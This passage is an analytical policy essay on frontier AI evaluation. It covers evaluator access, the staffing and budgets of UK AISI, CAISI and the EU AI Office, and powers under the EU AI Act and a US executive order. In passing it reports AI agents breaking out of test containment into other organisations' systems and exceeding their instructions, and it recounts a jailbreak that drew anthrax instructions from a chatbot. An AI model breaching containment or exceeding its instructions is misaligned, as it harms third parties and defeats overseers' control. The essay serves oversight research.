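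These concerns grew when OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. All three later said they worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. After the November announcement, Korbak wrote that auditors need real employee-level access and called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

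OpenAI defended the programme in a statement to NPR, saying that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Boise State Public Radio does not report why OpenAI dismissed the three, so its account is not evidence that their views on evaluators, or Korbak's work with evaluators, played a part. But whatever the reason, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators, because those employees may not know it either.

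METR proposed in October that developers allow evaluators to interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. A public letter from evaluators, signed by more than 200 researchers, also asks for protection from retaliation. Private interviews would help with Apollo's problem only if evaluators could use what they heard without revealing the source. One solution would be to let evaluators investigate a confidential tip through records they can already search, and ask the company for confirmation only if that failed.

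### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. Both kinds of evaluator can notice changes between formal reviews and look at an institution's working records instead of relying on a report prepared for them.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that Anthropic's arrangement compares poorly with bank supervision. Large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of experience. The six evaluators at Anthropic have to read internal reviews, training documents and incident reports while also designing their own tests, so they will leave much of the material unread. Krell still welcomes the arrangement but wants the number of embedded evaluators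 to grow as the models become more capable.

Even with more staff, outside AI evaluators would lack the legal powers of bank examiners, who work for a public authority. A bank can't refuse to admit examiners or replace them with a firm it prefers, and the authority can order it to change its practices. Anthropic invited METR voluntarily, chose it over other evaluators and negotiated what it may see. National banks in the United States pay for their supervision through fees, but they can't withhold the fees when they dislike a finding, so this creates less dependence than the free computing credits METR receives might.

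Examiners also need publicity much less than METR does, because their agency has the power to act on what they find. Their detailed findings usually stay confidential. If METR discovered that Anthropic had left a dangerous model unmonitored, it could tell the public and urge the company to fix the problem, but it could not order Anthropic to stop using the model.

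## Who has the staff, skills and money

Access is of little use to an institution without people who can interpret what it sees. In the spring of 2026, four specialists at UK AISI got a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes how they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it stopped refusing. An institution needs a machine-learning engineer to write such an algorithm and a microbiologist to judge whether the instructions would work. An intelligence analyst may know whether anyone who wants to use them could get the materials.

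### The skills a team needs

The invented case, in which a model got into 4 of 10 simulated company networks, calls for most of the following skills:

| Skill | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineering | finds the two runs that failed because the harness crashed, and knows which tools might have raised the score |
| Statistics | works out that three successes in seven valid runs fit any true rate from about 10% to 82% |
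| Cybersecurity | recognises that every success relied on known flaws in outdated software |
| Biology and chemistry | judges, in tests about weapons, whether a model's mistake would stop a novice |
| Intelligence on real attackers | knows whether gangs are short of people who can move through a network |
| Risk analysis | combines the number of attacks, the chance of success and the damage |
| Briefing | explains to a minister what has changed and how sure the experts are |

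Many machine-learning engineers know statistics, but few have spent years in a virology laboratory or investigated criminal gangs. Secrecy makes some combinations of knowledge even rarer, because an analyst who has read classified reports on attackers may not be allowed to discuss them with an engineer. Good organisations also have gaps in expertise, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research.

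Briefing is easy to underrate. Whoever briefs a minister has to word the uncertainty so that the minister will repeat it. In November 2026, UK AISI's two directors briefed the prime minister on the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham read their conclusion to a parliamentary committee with its caveat intact: they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). But in his statement for 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he said simply that "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point".

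### How many people there are

The table gives dates because the figures age quickly. A dash means that none of the sources discussed below gives a figure.

| Institution | Technical staff | All staff | Money | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | about 90 (August 2025), over 100 on its website (undated) | about 250 (August 2025) | £66 million a year (undated) | up to £145,000, except senior leaders (May 2026) |
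| CAISSI | — | — | $10 million appropriated, about $15 million in operating funds (fiscal 2026) | — |
| EU AI Office | 27 technology specialists hired in 2024 | over 125 (about September 2025), of whom two key units had 71 by August 2026 | €46.5 million, period not stated (2025) | $55,000 to $120,000 (2025) |
| EU Scientific Panel | 60 outside experts (August 2026) | — | — | — |
| METR | — | — | no payment for evaluations, but free model access and computing credits (2026) | — |

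Staff counts for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) differ by what they include. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives the institute's own figures for August 2025 of about 250 employees, including about 90 technical staff. The Star's May 2026 report mentions "roughly 100 employees", which probably means technical staff, since the institute would otherwise have lost more than half its people in nine months. The institute also has policy, operations and strategy teams, with some members from the prime minister's office and the national security community.

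The AI Office has well over 100 responsibilities, so its staff total is a poor guide to how many people there can interpret a test. The figure of 71 in Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) is more relevant because it covers two units, one for regulation and compliance and one for the risks of the most advanced models. Even these units need lawyers as well as evaluators.

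Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have set up institutes similar to the British one, but The Star gives no staff or budget figures for them. Australia opened its institute only in 2026.

Developers publish no count of the employees who interpret tests for dangerous capabilities. Such a count would be hard to define. Anthropic, for example, relied on 16 members of its technical staff for its judgement about automated research, and a count of its risk assessment teams might not include them. But without one, an outsider who learns that a developer had three weeks to interpret its results can't tell whether five or fifty people did the work.

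### What the budget figures measure

UK AISI has an annual budget of £66 million, or about $88 million. That is nearly nine times the roughly $10 million that The Star reports the US centre will receive this year. The Star also reports that the British government has backed UK AISI with £360 million, or about $480 million, but that total covers several years, while the American figure is for one year.

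In October 2026, the government promised UK AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The article doesn't give the period the money covers. If it all came in one year, the institute's budget for that year would nearly triple. Spread over four years, it would add £30 million a year, or about 45%.

The American figures of $10 million and $15 million are both correct for fiscal 2026. Congress appropriated $10 million. IFP's $15 million also includes half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. The loan was spread over two fiscal years, the second of which ended in September 2026, so the centre cannot count on the extra $5 million for 2027. The $10 million is also a maximum, because the wording that accompanied the appropriation, as quoted by the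 budget news service Federal Budget IQ, gives the centre "up to" that amount. The same wording sets a minimum of $55 million for AI work at NIST as a whole.

Transformer compares the AI Office's €46.5 million with the £100 million that UK AISI started with, but gives no period for either sum, so neither can be used to calculate what the institutions spend per employee.

Since METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, the money for its salaries has to come from elsewhere.

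### What $10 million buys

IFP, which wants Congress to give the US centre more money, estimated in 2026 what the centre would need to carry out the tasks in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It started from a salary of $195,200, the highest on the general federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. Multiplying this by 1.8 to cover benefits and NIST's internal running costs gives about $350,000 per employee. The whole appropriation would therefore pay for at most 28 people:

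$10,000,000 / $350,000 ≈ 28.6

This leaves nothing for computing. IFP adds 10% to staff costs for other overhead, then another 10% of the new total for contracts and grants, and 8% for computing. The full cost per employee is then:

$350,000 × 1.10 × (1 + 0.10 + 0.08) ≈ $454,000

Applying both figures to the budgets under discussion gives the following numbers of employees:

| Annual budget | Staff costs only | With overhead, contracts and computing |
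|---|---|---|
| $10 million (appropriation) | 28 | 22 |
| $15 million (operating funds in fiscal 2026) | 42 | 33 |
| $20 million (bill in the House of Representatives) | 57 | 44 |
| $26 million (IFP's limited version) | 74 | 57 |
| $84 million (IFP's full version) | 240 | 184 |

These headcounts are estimates, and the flat rate is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. But they show how thinly the centre has to spread its staff. If 20 of the 22 employees were technical and split evenly across biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and autonomous AI, each field would have five. The same people would also have to write standards, track foreign models and advise other agencies.

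IFP's limited centre could run basic tests of new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, and write baseline standards. It would have little capacity to work with the intelligence agencies on what to find out about foreign AI projects. The full version could do all of this much more often and more thoroughly. Its four main areas of work would cost $52 million, nearly half of it for developing evaluations and standards. Another $32 million would pay for leadership, support staff, overhead, contracts and computing.

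Some of IFP's assumptions look optimistic. It expects test suites to last many years without major updates, so that the staff who build them can move on to other work. But Anthropic's tests for automated research had mostly stopped being informative by early 2026, and OpenAI had to build a new cyber test after it suspected that parts of the old one were in Astra's training data. If a centre has to keep replacing its tests, it will need to keep those staff on test building.

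The computing budget is also small. At 8% of the base, it comes to about $680,000 of a $10 million total budget. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to read the records of that one incident. UK AISI is less constrained because it has priority access to public supercomputers.

IFP assumes 6 to 10 technical employees for each support employee, which it describes as similar to the ratios at UK AISI and METR. But only about 90 of UK AISI's 250 employees were technical in August 2025. These figures may be compatible if IFP doesn't count policy staff as support staff. If the US centre had the same proportion of technical staff as UK AISI, about 8 of the 22 employees in the table would be technical.

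Two other figures are close to IFP's estimate of the full cost. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who sponsored the House bill, expects the centre to need nearly $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026), and UK AISI's budget is about $88 million. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because IFP compared its staffing estimates with UK AISI's. The cost also depends on what the centre has to do. A centre that only checked developers' tests for cyber risks could manage with far fewer people than one that built its own tests in every field.

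Congress has been slow to provide such sums. Obernolte proposed raising the bill's $20 million to $100 million but withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. The president's 2027 budget request contains $27 million, roughly enough for IFP's limited version, but the administration prepared the request before the release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The Senate Appropriations Committee's November summary of a draft spending bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, listed $1.1 billion for NIST and no separate amount for the centre.

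### Hiring people and keeping them

The EU AI Office has had trouble hiring people to enforce the AI Act. Transformer attributes this to low pay, slow procedures and nationality rules. The advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 are good by European standards and lightly taxed, but technical employees of leading AI companies can earn more than a million dollars a year. Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Staff must be EU citizens, and the office is under pressure to balance 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said that even if the office could hire more European AI experts, there are very few of them.

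The vacancy for a lead scientific adviser mattered particularly for interpreting tests, because the job includes evaluating general-purpose models. Applications closed in December 2024. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced in August 2026 that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, had taken the post. The announcement came 20 months after applications closed and a day after the office's enforcement powers began.

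That summer, the Commission was also advertising new contract posts in the two units, which had 71 employees between them. It expected about 40 posts to become available during 2027. If it fills them all and nobody leaves, the units will have about 110 people. In December 2024, Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued that the compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200.

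UK AISI can pay more than the civil service usually does, and it accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical posts. Xander Davies, the American who leads its red team, chose it over a technology job in San Francisco. Higher pay only partly explains why people join. The institute's usual maximum of £145,000 is about $195,000, almost exactly the federal salary in IFP's model, and many of its employees turned down packages worth millions. They may have come for the work. UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access to Mythos for safety testing in April. A small agency with access only to public models would find it harder to attract the same people at the same salary.

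Some of the institute's recruits call their time in government a "tour of duty". Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology director, used the same phrase when he told Congress how the US centre could attract talent. Short stays bring in people with recent knowledge of how developers work, but frequent turnover reduces the amount of work an institute can do. Suppose each employee stays for two years, the post is then empty for four months, and each new employee works at half speed for the first six months. Each 28-month cycle yields 21 months of full work, so an institute with 28 posts gets the output of 21 people working at full speed.

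Tours of duty also create conflicts of interest if employees hope to return to the companies they assess. Ian Hogarth, UK AISI's chair, sold his early stake in Anthropic after he joined, and it would now be worth far more. Selling shares removes one conflict, but an institution can't as easily remove an employee's interest in a future job. It could bar employees from working on their former company's models and require a waiting period before they join a developer, though both rules would make recruitment harder.

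The US centre has had the least stable leadership. In April 2026, the government hired a director and dismissed them within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the next director, Fall, resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. In November, the centre still had no permanent director and had lost other employees, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story that doesn't report how many left or why. Raman also runs NIST, which has a budget of about $1.85 billion in fiscal 2026, and the centre receives about 0.5% of that.

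Three more senior officials were due to move to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays an October report by The Information. Three people would be roughly a tenth of the centre's staff if it has about as many employees as its funding would pay for. A White House official attributed the moves to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Some observers told the Associated Press that the closer connection might bring the centre more influence and money, while critics feared political interference with its findings. The moves would still leave the centre with fewer experienced people to supervise new testers.

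Applicants may also question the purpose of the job. In the longer Spanish version of the Associated Press story in El Comercio, a Peruvian newspaper, Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asks what role government tests have if companies are also encouraged to test themselves and hire outside evaluators. The centre stopped publishing its results in 2026, which makes it harder for applicants to see what they would achieve in a year there.

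UK AISI has lost a leader too. Jade Leung had been both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, so the person who briefed the prime minister knew how the institute had obtained its results. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would give up both full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons. As vice-chair, she still advises the government. Two directors remain to run the institute, which has 250 employees and can absorb such a loss more easily than an institution with 22.

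### What an institution can borrow

An institution without enough specialists can draw on outside experts. The EU's Scientific Panel is the largest formal arrangement of this kind, with 60 independent AI experts who advise the AI Office and national authorities. If each worked for the panel two days a month, they would provide 1,440 days a year, about as much as six or seven full-time employees. The panel covers more specialities than seven employees could, but it is much less suited to reading transcripts for three weeks before a release.

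Secondments provide people for longer. IFP notes that US agencies can lend each other staff, sometimes with the home agency still paying the salary, and can bring in people from universities on temporary assignments. It considers these measures too small to sustain even its limited version of the centre. The NIST foundation it proposes would raise more money and could run large fellowship programmes funded by industry and philanthropy. But a centre whose fellows depended on developers' donations would have some of the same conflicts of interest as an evaluator that depends on developers' computing credits.

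Contractors can build tests, as Scale AI did with DualChem, or run them. They can also offer analysis, but a client that can't check it then depends on the contractor instead of the developer.

Government partners with classified information know things that no AI evaluator can find out independently. IFP expects the US centre to develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, which have the relevant experts. Intelligence agencies may know whether a state is trying to steal a model, and Anthropic's risk rating for Mythos 5 depended on that question. But these partners may give the evaluator only a conclusion, such as "unlikely", without the evidence, so the evaluator can't tell whether a new test result should change that conclusion.

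Countries can also borrow from each other. In November, Burnham offered other governments UK AISI's expertise. A country without its own institute could learn a lot from British tests of a new model, but those tests wouldn't show whether its hospitals run the outdated software that the model can break into. The country would need its own people to find that out, and the British staff have limited time to help.

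All these arrangements need somebody inside the institution who understands enough of each field to ask the right question. Suppose officials ask a panel of virologists whether a chatbot's laboratory instructions would work. The virologists find a serious mistake in the sixth step and answer no. But if a user reported that the sixth step had failed, the chatbot might correct the mistake. The virologists miss this because they don't know how people use chatbots, and the officials miss it because they don't know virology. The institution therefore reaches the wrong conclusion, even though the virologists answered its question correctly.

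### Whether AI tools reduce the need for staff

AI tools let a small team cover more material, as they did in the Hugging Face investigation. But the computing credits they used there were worth slightly more than the annual cost of one employee in IFP's model, and people still had to check the results.

How much work such tools save depends on how much people still have to do. Suppose an evaluation takes 100 working days: 20 to run the tests, 40 to read transcripts, and 40 to design the tests, relate the results to a threat model and brief decision-makers. If AI cuts running tests and reading transcripts from 60 days to 6 but adds 10 days of checking, the total falls to 56. The saving disappears if the number of models to assess doubles. Developers also use AI to speed up their own work, so evaluators may need the saving just to keep up.

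The remaining work also requires more skill. A junior employee can count refusals in transcripts, but it takes experience to notice that an AI reader has overlooked much of the data. An institution that stopped hiring junior staff because AI could do their work might find after a few years that nobody had learned to check the AI's work. AI tools can help with the other skills too, for example by suggesting steps in an attack that the team has missed. But if a team with no biologist asks a model whether another model's laboratory advice is dangerous, nobody on the team can tell whether the answer is right. The tools are therefore most useful to institutions that already have expert staff.

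## Who has the power to act on results

A team with the right skills can establish that a model is dangerous and still be unable to do anything about it. Acting on a test result may require any of five powers: to demand information, to test the model, to publish the findings, to require changes, and to stop a release. An institution can have some of these without the others. UK AISI, for example, tests models and publishes many of its results but can't order a developer to change anything.

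Developers have all five powers over their own models. In the European Union, the AI Act also lets the European Commission compel developers to act, following procedures in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The US government relies mainly on voluntary arrangements, including those in *Executive Order 14409* (2026). The United Kingdom has no law on testing frontier models.

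| Power | European Union | United States (federal) | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Commission, through the AI Office (AI Act, Article 91) | no power specific to frontier models | no power specific to frontier models |
| Test a model | Commission or experts it appoints, with compulsory access (Article 92; Regulation 2026/1755) | CAISSI and other agencies, if the developer agrees (voluntary agreements; Executive Order 14409, section 3) | UK AISI, if the developer agrees (voluntary agreements) |
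| Publish findings | Commission, except for business secrets (Article 78) | CAISSI, until a reported halt in June 2026; the new cyber benchmark is classified (section 3) | UK AISI (no specific law) |
| Require changes | Commission (Article 93), backed by fines (Article 101) | no power specific to frontier models | no power specific to frontier models |
| Stop a release | Commission, within the EU (Article 93; Regulation 2026/1755, Article 5) | no power specific to frontier models; the order authorises no mandatory licensing (section 3) | no power specific to frontier models |

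American and British prosecutors, courts and legislative committees can get documents from AI companies under the same powers they use for any other company. But they usually do so after something has gone wrong, which is too late to inform a decision about a release.

### How the EU's powers would work

The AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three graduated powers, backed by fines, that the Commission's AI Office now has. Suppose the office has doubts about the invented developer, which wants to release its model in three weeks and says it has ruled out the possibility that the model could break into a typical small company's network.

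Under Article 91, the office could demand the developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. It could ask for the transcripts of all ten runs, including those where the harness crashed. A developer that fails to answer, or answers inaccurately, risks a fine, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini warns its clients.

Under Article 92, the Commission could test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can test only if the developer's information isn't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models. The EU's Scientific Panel can prompt such an investigation with a qualified alert, a formal warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The alert doesn't oblige the Commission to act, and the panel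 can't demand access on its own.

For such a test, the Commission's regulation lets it demand the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), the computers that run it, and every level of access the developer's own employees have. Anthropic voluntarily gave METR something close to this, while OpenAI's embedded evaluators have much less. The Commission could require it from both companies. It could also make a developer switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, since a developer that could read the tasks might train its next model to pass them.

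The rules on independence may make it harder to find evaluators. When appointing an expert, the Commission has to consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research would probably have to declare their recent agreements with OpenAI. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert. A strict reading of the rules would exclude many of the people who know frontier models best, but a lenient one would let evaluators work for the Commission while they depend on developers for their next project.

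Under Article 93, if the Commission finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can ask the developer to comply, to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The two sides may hold a structured dialogue first. The invented developer might offer to sell its model only to vetted customers, and the Commission could then make that commitment legally binding and take no further action.

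Under Article 101, a developer that breaks the rules or ignores such a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. But a company takes in 3% of its annual turnover in about 11 days, so a fast-growing developer might risk a fine to release a model several months earlier.

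The procedure is also slow compared with a release schedule. Before fining a developer, the Commission has to give it at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings. That response period alone is as long as the hypothetical developer plans to wait before release.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do so only if there is a risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the AI Act. An alarming test result would not be enough by itself. The Commission would have to argue, for example, that three successes in seven valid runs made the developer's rule-out unjustified, and that its risk assessment therefore fell short of what the law requires. To make that argument, the Commission would need people who can explain the test to lawyers.

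Even a successful order would apply only within the EU. The developer could still release the model elsewhere and use it internally. Developers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 also have longer to comply, generally until August 2027, according to Wilson Sonsini.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office prefers to start with informal discussions. In an online answer about the office's new powers, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with developers "a first tool of choice" and adds that the office may use its formal powers if the dialogues aren't sufficient.

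The office began using the formal powers within weeks. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first requests to 24 August. *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) gives 29 August, but this can't be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August.

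Most of the Commission's requests probably had little to do with dangerous capabilities. Mondaq describes two sets. One asked developers about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other mainly concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission did not disclose who had received the safety questions, so outsiders could not tell how many of the leading developers had to answer them.

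In the autumn, the office turned to the incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, which relays a Euronews report, the Commission considered the information volunteered by the two companies insufficient. The Scientific Panel helped write the office's questions to the companies. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* states that the office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessments and safety practices.

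These questions could fill a gap that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described to journalists in November. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If so, a company could report everything it knows and still leave out incidents. A regulator can demand only the records a company has kept, so it may also need to require better monitoring.

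It is also unclear whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Some lawyers conclude that it doesn't cover models that escaped from an internal test. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* disagrees. The official says the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, and that this happened with Hugging Face.

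Under the official's interpretation, the Commission could investigate an escape but could not check beforehand whether the test environment was secure, because the rules would apply only once the model had escaped. This is a large gap for a threat that arises mainly inside developers, such as AI agents that exceed their instructions.

By mid-October, the Commission had not found an infringement or imposed a sanction in these cases, according to Hardwareluxx. In November, Virkkunen still described a formal investigation as a possible next step. The EU also acquired the legal power to test frontier models before it had finished the facilities for doing so. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them.

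Virkkunen has also said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The AI Act is less strict. It requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a developer may release a model with dangerous capabilities if its safeguards are good enough. The Commission therefore has to judge the safeguards as well as the capabilities, and can't decide based on a developer's warning alone.

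### Voluntary testing in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It instructs several agencies to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. The director consults other officials, including the head of CISA, the agency that protects civilian government networks and critical infrastructure.

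The order also sets up a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer can also help choose these partners, which are meant to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Because the access period comes before the release to partners rather than to the public, the framework also covers models that a developer never intends to sell openly.

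The length of this period was controversial. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a draft in May allowed up to 90 days, but some industry officials wanted 14. By UK AISI's estimates, 14 days would allow only its lightest round of tests, while its most thorough round might fit into 30. But the agencies would have little time left to interpret the results, agree on what to do and warn the people who run vulnerable systems.

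The order's main limitation is that the government gets access only if the developer agrees. TechTarget questions whether the arrangement will stay voluntary in practice for companies that work for federal agencies or want government contracts. Such a company might fear losing business if it refused. That would give the government some influence, but mainly over developers that depend on federal customers, and those aren't necessarily the ones with the most dangerous models.

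The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help an expert team develop a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be designated a covered frontier model. CAISI can still test such a model under its own voluntary agreements, but the order does not provide for early access to it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch errors. It also objects that there are no public criteria for trusted partners. The first objection is stronger because cyber tests can easily go wrong. If the NSA capped the number of tokens too low, a dangerous model might fall below the threshold, and hardly anyone outside the classified process could notice. The tasks should stay secret because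 developers could otherwise train models on them, but this reason applies much less to the token limit, the number of runs or the size of the confidence interval.

CAISI has more experience than the NSA in publicly testing AI models, but a smaller role in this process. The agencies only have to consult the Secretary of Commerce, through the director of NIST, and BGR reports that the May draft didn't require even that. The order gives the decision to an agency with great expertise in hacking, but doesn't guarantee that specialists in evaluating AI models will influence it.

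### The halt to CAISSI's publications

CAISSI could not compel developers to do anything, but until 2026 it could publish what it found. On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the centre, then called CAISI, as concerns about national security grew. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter to two senior White House officials on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The letter refers to reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

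Budd supported a role for the NSA but asked the administration to let the centre continue its work and publish as much of it as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and said the centre had warned businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The centre had published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro as recently as 1 May.

There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals do the same. But the centre could publish success rates, confidence intervals and test conditions without describing the attack, as UK AISI often does. Secrecy also protects much less for models like DeepSeek's, which anyone can download and test. Withholding those results mainly affects those who can't run the tests themselves, such as a hospital choosing a model for its computer systems.

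The halt matters more in the United States than it would in the EU, where the regulator can order changes and doesn't need publicity to make a developer act. If CAISI can neither publish its findings nor compel developers to act on them, the findings have an effect only if the developer cooperates or another part of the government uses them.

### The White House Accord and state law

On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor with good access could find problems that no government test would reveal. But the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company could disregard its auditor's findings without breaking any law.

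Trump had said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a new Super Intelligence Force (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*, 2026). Clayton's position in the intelligence community could help with the parts of a threat model that AI evaluators can't assess. However, the appointment alone doesn't create a legal power to inspect models or delay their release.

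State law requires some disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, including the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law doesn't require an independent audit or let the state test a model before release. New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027.

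### How British findings lead to action

UK AISI has no legal power over developers and tests their models only with their agreement. It could not properly test GPT-5.5's safeguards. In a similar case, the European Commission could now require access under Article 92 of the EU AI Act.

The institute can easily get its findings to ministers because it is part of the government. Its directors can write to the prime minister, as they did in November 2026. The government can then change its own policies, raise the matter with the developer or propose a law, but it can't use the institute's findings to order a model off the market.

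Other public bodies can use the findings mainly to protect potential victims. After UK AISI published its Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre could relate them to the networks it helps defend. A financial regulator that reads the same results can't make OpenAI change its model either, but it can ask banks how quickly they fix known flaws and require improvements if they are too slow. If the threat is a gang that attacks neglected networks, this may reduce the risk more than restricting one model, because the gang could switch to another.

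A regulator needs to understand an evaluation result to act on it well. A bank supervisor who knew only that a model had succeeded in 12 of 12 runs might expect an immediate wave of attacks. UK AISI can explain the conditions of the test, but the bank and its supervisor have to work out which of the bank's systems resemble the test network.

### Claude Mythos Preview, from results to action

The release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 tested how well these institutions could work together. Anthropic knew about the model's abilities first. According to *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026), the company announced the model but withheld it from the public because it considered the cybersecurity threat too great.

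Anthropic had the expertise to interpret its tests, access to all the evidence and the authority to withhold the model, but it wasn't independent. It chose the more cautious option, so its commercial interests don't seem to have led to a premature public release. Other institutions still had to decide how far to trust a warning from a company that was also showing how powerful its new product was.

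UK AISI could check the warning because it had access to the model for safety testing. Its results on a simulated company network supported the warning, but the network had no active defenders, a limitation that mattered to anyone advising a well-protected bank. The institute had expertise, access and independence from Anthropic, but no authority over Anthropic or the American organisations that might be attacked.

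Within days, according to IFP, the White House hastily set up a task force of several agencies, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called the heads of banks to an impromptu meeting. Involving the banks made sense because the Federal Reserve supervises many of them and can require them to correct weaknesses. It therefore had authority over potential victims, although it had none over Anthropic.

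At this point, the federal government lacked expertise in the right places. IFP argues that officials had more than a year of warning that models were approaching this level, but that too few people in government could track AI progress and explain it to policymakers. A supervisor with such staff could have decided in advance which banking systems to check first if a model learned to find and exploit software flaws. Without them, bank heads could learn that the danger had grown but would still have to work out which of their own systems were at risk.

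CISA knows the government's civilian networks and can order agencies to fix them, but IFP reports that the agency still had no access to Mythos weeks after the release. IFP doesn't explain why. One likely reason is that no federal law required Anthropic to give the model to every agency that needed it, and the voluntary framework for early access did not yet exist. CISA's experts could read what others had found, but they could not use the model to look for flaws in the systems they protect.

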